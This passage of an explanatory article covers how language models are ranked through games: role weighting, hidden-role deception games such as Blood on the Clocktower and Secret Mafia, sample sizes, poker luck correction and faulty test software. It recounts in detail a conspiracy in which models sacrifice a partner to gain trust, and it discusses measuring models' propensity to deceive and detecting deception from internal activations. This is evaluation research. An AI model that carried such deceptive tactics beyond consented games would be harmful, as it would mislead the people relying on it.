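Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that a plain average lets a model rank highly by doing well at common, easy tasks while failing at critical ones. The Seer role supports this argument because it fills only one seat in eight, so a serious weakness in it barely affects a model's average, although the Seer's information can decide the game. A role in which all models do equally well can't help rank them.

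But a role that separates models may not be important. Models might perform differently as the Seer because some handle private notes badly, which may have little to do with strategy. The weights also depend on which models take part, so adding a model can change how much a role counts for the others.

Rewarding separation can also narrow what developers work on. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues described earlier, models that maximised their Elo ratings became even more specialised when each round added whichever of 64 candidate prompts produced the largest average gap between models. The largest gaps were in the skill that developers were already improving, so the new prompts tested that skill again. When equilibrium ratings guided the choice of both models and prompts, the prompts stayed varied too. This is some reason to prefer Game Arena's method to weighting each role by its average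 gap, though the simulation was very simple.

Giving more weight to the roles that best separate models is reasonable for finding out where models differ, but not for predicting how often they will win. Game Arena's choice of weights mattered little in this case because every weighting method produced the same ranking. With more specialised models, the choice could determine which one ranks first, so testers should publish the win rates for each role and let readers apply their own weights.

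## What have games of deception and detection shown?

Separate scores for each role are especially useful in hidden-role games because the informed minority has to mislead, while the uninformed majority has to work out who is lying. In Among Us, a video game that researchers have adapted for language models, most players are Crewmates, who complete tasks, while a few Impostors try to kill them without getting caught. Players act privately during the task phases, then meet to share suspicions and vote someone out (*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

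Role bias can be large in these games. Suppose two of six players are liars, who kill a villager each night and win once they make up half the survivors. The villagers exile one player at random each day, and nobody has special powers. Five players remain after the first night, so the villagers have a 2 in 5 chance of exiling a liar. If they miss, the liars win. If they exile one, the second night leaves one liar and two villagers, and the chance of exiling the last liar is 1 in 3. The villagers therefore win 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15 of games, or 13%. With two liars among eight players, they win 23%.

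### Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, spent about $20,000 having models play Blood on the Clocktower and published the results in November 2026. Every player in the game has a role with its own power. The Demon secretly kills a player each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon in a daytime vote. Some good players' powers give them information about others, but the rules can make this information false, so a player whose report is wrong may be honest.

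Patel ran 386 games, with each team made up of copies of one model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 92% against it.

OpenAI's models improved even more over a similar period. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of Patel's results, puts GPT-6 Astra 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. That gap corresponds to a 97% win rate for GPT-6 Astra and places GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Claude Opus 4.6.

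Patel concludes that models have become much better at staying coherent over a long game, coordinating with one another and reasoning strategically. The ratings show that something important improved, but they can't show how much each ability contributed.

### How one conspiracy worked

In one recorded game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good team.

1. The Demon, a player called Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil.
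2. An evil partner called Alex held the role of Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron dies. Alex privately told Harper to accuse him, calling himself "expendable".
3. Alex also looked ahead to what might happen after his death. If one of the good players was the Undertaker, who learns the role of anyone the village executes, that player would confirm the accusation.
4. Harper accused Alex, and the village executed him.
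5. The real Undertaker truthfully announced that Alex had been the Baron, and concluded that Harper's information was real.
6. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

Alex was evil, as the Undertaker honestly reported, and this evidence convinced the village. But the village overlooked that an evil player would also have known Alex was evil.

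Whether the mistake was careless depends on how often evil players betray their partners. Suppose the village thinks Harper is equally likely to be an honest Investigator or an evil player, and an honest Investigator's accusation proves correct half the time. If evil players accuse a partner 5% of the time, then after a correct accusation Harper is ten times as likely to be honest as evil, and trusting Harper is reasonable. If they do it half the time, a correct accusation is no evidence either way. The village therefore needs to know how its opponents tend to lie, as well as how to reason from clues.

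In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6, and the village had correctly identified the Demon. One of the Demon's partners could take over his role if he died, so she joined the calls for his execution. She also proposed that the village next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint if the game continued. He really was the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the village lose at once, but he agreed because he expected the Demon's death to end the game. She made this plan in response to the village's actions, so it required more than sticking to a prepared lie.

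Patel also says the games reveal limits in how well models plan and reason over a long game. He chose these two schemes because they impressed him, so they show what current models can do but not how often they do it. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has 538 games with each player's reasoning, so other researchers could count how often such schemes occur and how often they fail.

The final score counts Harper's game as one win for the evil team. It doesn't show whether Alex's idea was unusually good or the village was unusually trusting, and a clumsier lie might have produced the same result.

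### Scoring liars and detectors separately

Testers can isolate one ability by keeping the other side fixed. *AvalonBench* (2023) did this with Avalon, a game in which hidden evil players try to sabotage a series of group missions. ChatGPT won 22.2% of games when it played the good side against rule-based evil bots. A rule-based good bot won 38.2% against the same opponents, an advantage of about 134 Elo points. This result is three years old. Also, doing well against scripted opponents wouldn't show that a model could catch a liar who improvises.

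Blanco reports that in Patel's benchmark, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are almost equally good on the evil team, and that OpenAI's advantage comes from the good team, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. The difference between the two companies therefore apparently lies in detection, although the most striking stories from the benchmark are about deception. This doesn't establish that detection also explains the 430-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6, because the company comparison averages over several models.

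Win rates also don't show how a player deceived the others. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study of Among Us by Milkowski and Weninger (2026), which found that Impostors relied more on equivocation (vague or evasive statements) than on outright lies. A test that counts false statements would miss much of this, and would not flag the Undertaker's report about Alex. *Lies We Can See* also notes that players in text-only games can't deceive others through movement. It rebuilds Among Us in the three-dimensional world of Minecraft, where models see images, walk around and speak in meetings, so an Impostor can try to look innocent through its actions as well as its words.

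### The MindGames competition

*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents across four games. Many of these agents combined a language model with extra training, memory or software for tracking the game. One game, Secret Mafia, had two Mafia members, a Doctor, a Detective and two ordinary Villagers. In the final stage, 55 agents played 882 games of Secret Mafia.

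The organisers compared each agent's win rate in each role with its average across all its roles. Agents consistently did better as Mafia and tended to do worse in the other roles. The organisers attribute this to an advantage built into the Mafia role, which is plausible, since villagers who exile players at random win only 13% of the time in a game of this size. The higher win rate as Mafia isn't evidence that the agents lied better than they detected lies. In Clocktower Radio's games, by contrast, the good team won more often.

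Errors were a larger problem, with at least one agent breaking the rules in 50.3% of the final-stage games, usually by making an invalid move or trying to protect a player who was already dead. The software corrected many of these errors, but a second consecutive error could remove a player or end the game. The top-ranked agent built on a small model, from the team RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129 of those games and ended 61 by forfeiting. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12, so agents had little time to deceive or investigate.

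An agent could therefore rise in the ranking just by following the rules while its opponents failed to. The organisers suggest two warning signs: errors occur in more than about 30% of games, and the median game that ends early stops before half its expected length. When both are present, they say, a ranking measures how well agents survive other agents' failures rather than their strategic skill. By this standard, the competition's Secret Mafia ranking is weak evidence of which agent was best at lying.

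The teams' own experiments are more informative. When one team added a layer for memory and deduction to its agent, the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. An agent with the same design won 45% of its games after training on examples of play from a stronger model. A layer for recording suspicions doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned to record them well.

### Does deception improve faster than detection?

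Game results can show whether a model has improved more at lying or at detecting lies, but not which of the two it does better. To measure this, a tester needs to keep the old model and have both the old and new versions play each side. The table gives made-up win rates for the liars in such a test.

| Liars | Against the old model's villagers | Against the new model's villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 20% |
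| New model | 60% | 36% |

Replacing the old liars with new ones raises the liars' win rate against the old villagers from 40% to 60%, an improvement of 141 Elo points. Replacing the old villagers with new ones lowers the old liars' win rate from 40% to 20%, a 170-point improvement in detection. The rules are the same throughout, so any advantage they give either side cancels out. In this example, the new model has improved slightly more at detection than at deception.

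Having each generation of a model play only against itself takes fewer games. The liars' win rate would rise if deception improved faster than detection, and fall if detection improved faster. Here it falls from 40% to 36%. This result can't show whether both abilities improved greatly or neither changed much, so the full table is worth the extra games.

The closest thing to such a comparison in Clocktower Radio's data is between DeepSeek V3.2 and the later V4 Pro. V4 Pro's win rate was higher by the equivalent of about 450 Elo points on the good team and 185 on the evil team. This suggests that detection improved more than deception, but the two versions may have faced different opponents, and V4 Pro's opponents weren't frozen copies of older models.

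Two teams in the MindGames competition also reported larger gains for villagers. One improved its results ninefold as Villagers and two and a half times as Mafia. Another raised its Villager win rate from 16% to 60% while its Mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%. The organisers conclude that models find the informed roles easier than deduction under uncertainty. But multiples exaggerate the difference, because a side that already wins 88% of its games can't double its win rate. On the Elo scale, a rise from 16% to 60% is a gain of 359 points, while a rise from 88% to 96% would be a gain of 206. These gains also came from changing the software and training around a model, so they don't show what happens when AI companies release stronger models.

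Stronger models seem to be better liars. *Lies We Can See* cites a 2023 study by O'Gara as finding that they deceive more effectively because they are more persuasive in discussion. This finding does not show whether detection improves as quickly as deception.

These games suggest that detection has improved more than deception, but the evidence is weak because no comparison measured both abilities against fixed opponents. The MindGames organisers have released a set of frozen agents that would make this possible. A new agent plays 96 games of Secret Mafia against them, balanced across seats and roles, and receives a separate win rate for each role. The Secret Mafia opponents come from the division for models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the organisers chose strong ones that rarely broke the rules. Frontier models may beat them so often in both roles that further improvement becomes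 hard to measure. Testers would then need to freeze stronger opponents too.

### What if a model doesn't want to lie?

A low deception score may reflect a model's tendency to be honest rather than an inability to deceive. Developers train most chatbots to be honest, and a model that follows this training too closely will do badly in the werewolf role, which requires lying. If a company makes its next model more honest, the model's deception score could fall even if its ability to deceive has grown.

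The usual reply is that models deceive in hidden-role games because they are instructed to. The prompt assigns the model to the evil side, explains that bluffing is part of the game and makes the team's victory the goal. All the players have agreed to rules that allow lying, so a model can lie without breaking a general commitment to honesty. Patel's games support this reply, since models from both Anthropic and OpenAI planned elaborate deceptions once they had evil roles.

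Role instructions reduce models' reluctance to lie but do not remove it. Several MindGames teams reported that their models were still reluctant to lie explicitly when playing as Mafia. The organisers attribute this to training on human feedback, which rewards truthful answers. The equivocation that Milkowski and Weninger found is harder to interpret. A vague answer may be a clever choice, because nobody can disprove it, or a way for a reluctant model to avoid saying something false.

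A tester can look for reluctance by changing how clearly the instructions permit lying. If a model wins far more often in the evil role when the prompt says that lying is expected and harmless, the earlier score understated its ability. If its win rate doesn't change, the model may be unable to lie well, or the stronger wording may not have overcome its reluctance. A tester can also examine the parts of the evil role that require no false statements. A model that chooses its night-time victims cleverly but confesses when questioned probably understands the strategy.

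Agents can also confess by accident. In the MindGames competition, some agents gave away their partners because their private reasoning ended up in their public messages. Several teams fixed this by having the model reason in a separate block and passing only the final message to the other players. An agent without this separation faces a harder task than a human player, whose thoughts are automatically private.

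Looking inside a model may help distinguish a model that is unwilling to lie from one that lies badly. *Lies We Can See* cites Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), who studied Among Us and found that deception is detectable from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A reliable method could show that a model tried to deceive even when nobody believed it. It would not measure how well models detect one another's deception, because players see only messages and actions.

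Some researchers directly study propensity to deceive, meaning how readily a model does so. *Four Bridges* (2026) places an informed agent in a game with uninformed ones and measures its propensity under different prompts. A panel of judges classifies the agents' behaviour for deception, initiative and scepticism. A propensity test has to let the model choose whether to deceive, while a test of ability should push it to deceive as well as it can. If a game's instructions are vague, a single win rate cannot separate propensity from ability.

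Reluctance to lie also inflates detection scores when most models in a tournament share it, because villagers catch reluctant liars easily. The scores could collapse when a model that lies readily joins, even though the villagers play as before. To measure detection, a tester therefore needs opponents known to lie well, however reluctant the models under test are.

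## How many games does a reliable ranking take?

A win rate from a few games can be far from a player's true strength. If a player's true chance of winning is p, and the games are independent and have no draws, its win rate after n games will usually (95% of the time) fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p. For two equal players and 40 games, this margin is 15.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 34.5% to 65.5%. Either player could easily look 111 Elo points stronger than the other. Halving the margin takes four times as many games.

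| Games between equal players | 95% interval for the win rate | Margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 252 |
| 40 | 34.5% to 65.5% | 111 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 69 |
| 385 | 45% to 55% | 35 |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 22 |
| 10,000 | 49% to 51% | 7 |

Draws make results less variable. If half the games end in draws and each draw counts as half a win, the margin of error after 40 games falls to 11 percentage points.

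Suppose one player's true win rate against another is 55%. If it scores exactly 55% over about 385 games, the 95% confidence interval just excludes an even result. But it will score below 55% about half the time, so 385 games give only a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance takes about 785 games, or nearly 20,000 if the true win rate is 51%.

### Pooling results across opponents

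Few testers can afford to run 785 games for every pair of language models. In Game Arena's chess contest, each pair played 40 games, but with eleven models taking part, each model played 400, and a Bradley–Terry rating uses all of them. If A scores 60% against C and B scores 55% against C, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A would score about 55% against B, even if they never meet. In a round robin of eleven equal players with 40 games per pair, the estimated gap between any two is as precise as if they had played each other 220 times. This cuts the margin of error from 111 Elo points to about 46.

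The gain is smaller when players are unequal. A game with a 90% favourite provides about a third as much information about the Elo gap as an even game, and one with a 99% favourite provides 4% as much. The chess intervals that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report still extend 65 to 108 points on each side. The researchers set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, so any error in measuring it shifts all the other ratings together. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap even when the games clearly show which is stronger, so a tester should calculate an interval for the difference between their ratings.

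Pooling assumes that one strength number predicts a system's results against every opponent. If A beats C only because its style works well against C, using C to compare A with other systems is misleading, and more games against C won't correct the error.

A tester can also pool results from different games. In CodeClash, each pair of models played ten tournaments per arena, so each model played 420 across seven opponents and six arenas. When Yang and colleagues resampled their results, more than 98% of pairs kept their order. With 28 pairs, that is about one reversed pair for every two resamples. The overall ranking is fairly stable for this mix of arenas, but each model's rating in a single arena depends on 70 tournaments.

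### Game Arena's poker contest

Poker takes many more games because good players often lose large pots to lucky cards. Game Arena uses two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones and can bet any amount up to all their chips. A model's score is its average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds. The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes at the start of each hand, and both players begin every hand with chips worth 100 big blinds.

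Each pair of models played 20,000 hands in episodes of 100. Within an episode, the models saw the full record of earlier hands, including the opponent's private cards, so they could learn each other's habits. The ten models formed 45 pairs and played 900,000 hands in total, with each model playing 180,000.

As described earlier, the models play every sequence of cards twice, swapping seats the second time. If the two results for the same deal have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

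(σ² / 2) × (1 + ρ),

where σ² is the variance of a single hand. Good cards for one seat are usually bad for the other, so ρ tends to be negative. If it were −0.5, duplicate deals would give the same precision as twice as many ordinary hands.

Hands within an episode aren't independent, because a model that misreads its opponent early may repeat the mistake. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the hands of an episode would double the variance of the average, since 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99. The 20,000 hands would then be only as informative as about 10,000 independent ones. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore resample whole episodes. They draw episodes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, recalculate the scores, and do this many times to see how much the scores vary. Each draw should include both an episode and its mirror image, because drawing them separately would ignore the benefit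 of the duplicate deals.

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | −27 to −10 |
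| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 |

GPT-5.2 is clearly first, and it won 57% to 76% of its matches against each opponent. The order of o3 and Grok 4 is still unsettled after 180,000 hands each. Their scores differ by 2.6, with a margin of error of about 14, so separating them would take roughly 30 times as many hands.

Grok 4 came third despite having a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, because its winning margins were large. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result in the contest. A model that took 200 big blinds per 100 hands from one opponent and broke even with the other eight would average +22, enough for fourth place here. By contrast, o3 lost only to GPT-5.2 and tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

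GPT-5 mini accounts for about two-thirds of the four losing models' combined losses, so the order of the winners depends partly on how well each exploited it. The intervals reflect the luck of the cards but not the choice of opponents, and playing more hands against the same nine opponents wouldn't change that.

The number of hands a tester needs also depends on how the models play. When the opponent opened with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time, which tends to create large pots. Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised again only 6% of the time and folded 44% of the time. Grok 4's margin of error is three times as large as Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, so it would need about nine times as many hands to reach the same precision.

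### Subtracting luck from the score

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, estimate how much luck affected each hand and subtract it. Their method needs a value function, which estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. After each random event, such as the dealing of a card, the tester adds a correction to the result:

correction = average estimate over all possible outcomes − estimate after the actual outcome.

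Suppose the next card is equally likely to be good or bad for a player, and the value function estimates the player's result at +6 chips after the good card and −4 after the bad one, an average of +1. If the good card comes and the player wins 8 chips, the correction is 1 − 6 = −5 and the corrected result is 3. If the bad card comes and the player loses 3, the correction is 1 + 4 = +5 and the corrected result is 2. The average is 2.5 with or without the corrections, but the corrected results are much closer together. Inaccurate estimates would remove less of the luck, but they wouldn't favour either player on average.

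AIVAT also corrects for a player's own random choices if the tester knows the probabilities of those choices, and averages over the private cards that this player could have held. In no-limit hold'em, it reduced the standard deviation of a single hand from about 26 chips to 8, so a tester needs only about a tenth as many hands. This reduction can determine whether a match is conclusive. In an earlier match, human professionals beat the program Claudico by over 9 big blinds per 100 hands, a huge margin in poker, but even after 80,000 hands the result had only borderline statistical significance.

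Luck can put a weaker player ahead even after thousands of hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against a near-equilibrium poker program. GPT-5.4 won 29 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 won 21. After correction for luck, these became losses of 18 and 20, with both 95% intervals entirely below zero.

Raw results are noisy, which makes such reversals less surprising. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) analysed 71,439 hands from 15 sets of matches between language-model agents and fixed opponents, and found that AIVAT typically reduced the variance 54-fold. If it reduced the variance by the same factor in GPT-5.4's match, the model's raw score had a standard error of about 27 big blinds per 100 hands.

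AIVAT is much less useful when two language models play each other, because the tester doesn't know how likely each model was to choose each action. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with the 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played against professionals. In raw chips, Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. Its developers, who knew its action probabilities, used AIVAT to calculate a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. An older method that corrects only for the cards gave a standard error of 8.5. Kim and Sandholm reduced it to 7.5 by giving less weight to hands whose corrections were uncertain, which would reduce the number of hands needed by about a quarter. Duplicate deals don't require knowing either player's probabilities, so they suit a contest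 like Game Arena's better.

The tester must also choose the value function before seeing the results. When Kim and Sandholm fitted value functions to the finished Pluribus hands, they could get overwhelming statistical significance for the conclusion that any one of the 14 players had won, or that the same player had lost.

### Cycles that come from luck

Too few games can also make players look intransitive. If three players are equal, luck decides who comes out ahead in each pairing. Two of the eight possible combinations of winners form a cycle, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

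Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked for this in Werewolf by resampling their 31,472 games. Resamples of 1,000 games averaged 2.05 cycles among the eight models. Resamples as large as the full data set averaged 0.05, and the full data set contains none. A tester who stopped after 1,000 games could easily have reported cycles among models with a consistent order. A tester should treat a cycle as real only if each of its three results is statistically significant or the cycle reappears in new games.

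### Spending games where they matter

Playing thousands of games with a slow model is expensive. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, compared with $72 and 20 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 38 cents a hand, GPT-5.4 would cost about $69,000 in a contest with 180,000 hands per model.

Stopping as soon as one player is significantly ahead produces many false winners, though it would save money. Li, Chen and Huang simulated 2,000 poker contests in which neither side had an advantage. They checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand, from the 30th to the 5,000th, and stopped when it excluded a tie. This rule produced a false winner in 61% of the contests, usually within about 60 hands.

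The proposed remedy is a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed to remain valid however often the tester checks it. The practical version still produced a false winner in 10% of the contests, twice the intended rate. With this version, AIVAT cut the number of hands needed for a margin of one big blind per hand by a factor of 74. But that margin, equal to 100 big blinds per 100 hands, is larger than any model's average win or loss in Game Arena. A stricter version produced no false winners, but with it AIVAT cut the number of hands by a factor of only 1.4.

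A simpler approach is to plan the stages in advance. In the Exploding Kittens tournament described earlier, Ananda Kumar had the top 20 programs play each other again, with four times as many games per pair. This cut the margin of error for each pair from 4.4 percentage points to 2.2. It also corrected for a bias in the first stage. Programs that reach the top 20 have usually had some luck, so their first results overstate their strength.

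Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every pair the same number of games, which they acknowledge wastes computing power on one-sided matches. GPT-5 mini was so far behind at poker that about 4,000 of its 180,000 hands would have been enough to place it last. They suggest an adaptive scheduler that gives more games to closely matched pairs. But if Grok 4 had played fewer hands against GPT-5 mini, Grok 4's average winnings would have fallen without any change in its play. Testers can prevent this by scoring each pairing separately and then weighting all opponents equally.

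There is little evidence so far about which scheduler works best. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods by how quickly their rankings approached the correct one as results came in. Elo ratings based on randomly chosen pairs did consistently well. A method that favoured agents with high average scores when sampling did well on artificial data, but on Atari games its average error in identifying and ordering the top three agents was about seven times Elo's. The adaptive sampling may not be the cause, because a method that also ranked agents by average score but sampled them at random did just as badly. Lanctot and colleagues left to future work the strategy most relevant to close contests, which is to choose the comparisons whose outcomes are most uncertain.

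## Does the score reflect strategy, or memory and test software?

Playing more games reduces a score's margin of error but doesn't ensure that the score measures strategic ability. A model may win by reproducing published advice about the game from its training data, or lose because the test software parses its answers incorrectly. Results can also change with the wording of the prompt and the length of the model's reasoning.

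### Recognising a game or solving it

A test is contaminated when its material or solutions appear in a model's training data. Well-known games are especially prone to contamination because many books and websites explain how to play them. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3.5-9B answered perfectly on textbook games but failed on most anonymous payoff tables.

The model failed even though the standard was lenient. It had to propose a mixed strategy for each player, and an answer passed if the players' combined regret was less than a fifth of the difference between the table's largest and smallest payoffs. However, the anonymous tables also had random payoffs, unlike the textbook games, so part of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. A tester could isolate the effect of recognition by presenting a textbook game's own payoffs under neutral labels.

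Nie and colleagues then tested whether the model could learn a method by training it on new tables with two or three actions per side, along with the correct equilibria. Counting the best of four attempts, success rose from 2% to 61% on tables with five actions and from zero to 32% on tables with seven, neither of which the training included. Counting only the first attempt, the trained model succeeded on 33% and 12%, and the untrained model on none. The trained model's score hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the rows and columns, which suggests that it had learned more than a habit tied to positions in the table.

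A different training method rewarded the model for low exploitability without showing it any equilibria. Three runs succeeded on 58%, 40% and 14% of the tables with five actions, so the results depended heavily on chance.

These gains suggest that a model that has practised on a generator's games will have an advantage even on new games from the same generator. *GENSTRAT* says that fresh games don't rule out the transfer of general strategic knowledge, and that it aims to measure such transfer. That is reasonable for knowledge the model picked up elsewhere, but less reasonable if a company has trained the model on thousands of games from the generator itself.

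### Making an easy game look hard

The trained models failed when games reached about twelve actions per side. To find the cause, Nie and colleagues padded three-action games until they resembled larger ones.

| Game given to the trained model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Three actions per side, with irrelevant text to match the length of a twelve-action prompt | 83% |
| Three useful actions per side and nine bad ones | 95% |
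| Three original actions per side and nine with random payoffs | 6% |
| Ordinary table with twelve actions per side | 1–7% |

In the version with bad actions, each added row gives the row player a lower payoff than any entry in the original table, so the row player should never choose it. With those rows ruled out, each added column is worse for the column player than any original column. The equilibrium therefore stays the same, but the model has to write twelve probabilities for each player, nine of them zero.

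The model handled both long prompts and long answers, so neither is enough to explain the breakdown. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model reasons about which actions are bad, because the added payoffs lay outside the original range and the model could have identified them by their size.

A larger table isn't always a harder test. When the researchers drew payoffs from a bell curve, playing all twenty actions equally often passed the test on every twenty-action table, because this strategy tends to be nearly optimal in large random tables. A tester who didn't check how such a crude strategy scores could mistake it for skill.

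The answer format also caused failures. Training on tables with three to five actions raised success on seven-action tables from 32% to 62%, but the share of usable answers on twelve-action tables fell from 99% to zero. In another experiment, the model learned to write out its working first and gave usable answers to 93% of the twelve-action tables, but succeeded on only 4%. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a model found no good strategy or that it couldn't write its strategy in the required form.

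### Game Arena's chess

Chess is harder to disguise than a payoff table, and models have read vast numbers of recorded games. In the contest run by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, each model played White in 20 of its 40 games against each opponent. Before every move, the model received the position in a standard notation and a record of the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it chose an illegal move, the test software reported only that the move was illegal, and a fourth failure on the same turn lost the game.

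All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, in which Black answers the advance of White's king's pawn by moving the c-pawn two squares. To test whether the ranking depended on such habits, the researchers held a second contest in which every game began from one of 20 popular openings, consisting of one move by each side.

| Model | Elo from the normal starting position | Elo from set openings |
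|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the top two models swapped places, and they were almost level in both contests, so the ranking doesn't depend on the Sicilian Defence. But books cover the other popular openings too, and most of their advice still applies after one move by each side. Shuffling the pieces on the back row would be a stronger test of whether models can manage without that advice.

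The timing of the advantage is more informative. The models were roughly level in the opening and drew apart in the middle of the game, according to estimates by the chess engine Stockfish. If memorised openings explained the ranking, the better-prepared models should have been ahead early.

The two Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2 rejected illegal moves per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had more than five and often more than ten. In games with many illegal moves, these also came late, with typically only 10–20% in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because models have memorised standard openings, which would let them play legal moves without tracking the board carefully.

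Losing probably also contributes to illegal moves. A common error was to leave the king in check, and a player in check has few legal moves. Models had more moves rejected against stronger opponents. The ratings therefore combine two abilities, keeping track of the board and choosing a good move. Repeating the contest while giving models a list of legal moves would show how much each ability matters.

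### Games invented by a language model

Another way to avoid memorised solutions is to have a language model invent the games. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces gg-bench, a set of 126 two-player games made this way. For each game, OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules in English, a program to run it and a description of the permitted actions. The researchers then filtered the games for quality and variety. A model's score is its win rate against an agent trained by self-play.

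A language model can invent a wider range of games than a generator built from fixed modules, such as GENSTRAT, but the evaluator has less control over the games. A game may be a familiar one under a new name, or its program may not match the written rules, in which case a model can lose by following those rules. The 126 games can also end up in training data now that they are public, so the method will stay useful only if researchers keep generating new ones.

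### Empty answers recorded as moves

Even a game no model has seen can produce false scores if the test software enters moves the model never chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this fault in their own benchmark. Seven models had played 1,855 games across five types: a bluffing game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a word-matching game, a clue-giving game and a sealed-bid auction.

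The researchers limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, so models that reason at length often used it up before giving an answer. The software then entered a fixed move without marking it as a substitute. Kimi K2, one of these models, was affected most.

| Game | Move that the software entered | Share of Kimi K2's moves affected | How Kimi K2 appeared to play |
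|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | The lowest possible claim | 99.5% | Almost never bluffed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% | Exploited cooperative partners |
| Auction | Half the item's value | 89% | Bid as the equilibrium recommends |

In the first release of their study, Pechon-Elkins and Chun credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing" in the prisoner's dilemma. But the test software had made those defections on Kimi K2's behalf, and the other models scored nothing against Kimi K2 because they mostly cooperated while the software defected. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since withdrawn their whole account of how Kimi K2 plays.

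The fault also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly. Wins over opponents that weren't really playing raised these models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, losses to automatic defectors lowered their ratings by 116 to 144 points. After the researchers removed the invalid results, which also meant dropping two models from the bluffing game's ranking, the gap between the best and worst models in that game fell from 626 points to 136.

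The first release had also reported a strong trade-off between skill at the clue-giving game and skill at bluffing, with a correlation of −0.95. Only four models had enough valid data in both games to check this, and their correlation was −0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models are too few to show whether the trade-off exists, because even a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the two rankings would happen by chance one time in twelve.

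To find the substitutes, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared every recorded move with the model's original answer. They kept a model in a game's ranking if at least half of its moves matched, which is a rather low threshold. GPT-5-mini leads the clue-giving game by a wide margin, although 24% of its recorded moves there did not match its original answers.

*GENSTRAT* shows that a test can keep this problem small. Its software substitutes a random legal move when it can't read an answer, and it records each substitution. Seven of the twelve models had no substitutions, and the highest rate was 0.33% of moves. The developers also found that a software fault could turn a legal answer into a random move. They replayed 45 matches because of this fault and an error in displaying the rules.

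A substitute move can favour a particular style even when errors are rare. In Game Arena's poker contest, a model that makes two illegal choices in a row automatically checks if it can and otherwise folds, so a model that often makes such errors would look cautious. In Werewolf, the model forfeits its turn instead, which could look like deliberate silence.

### A wrong target that the data seemed to confirm

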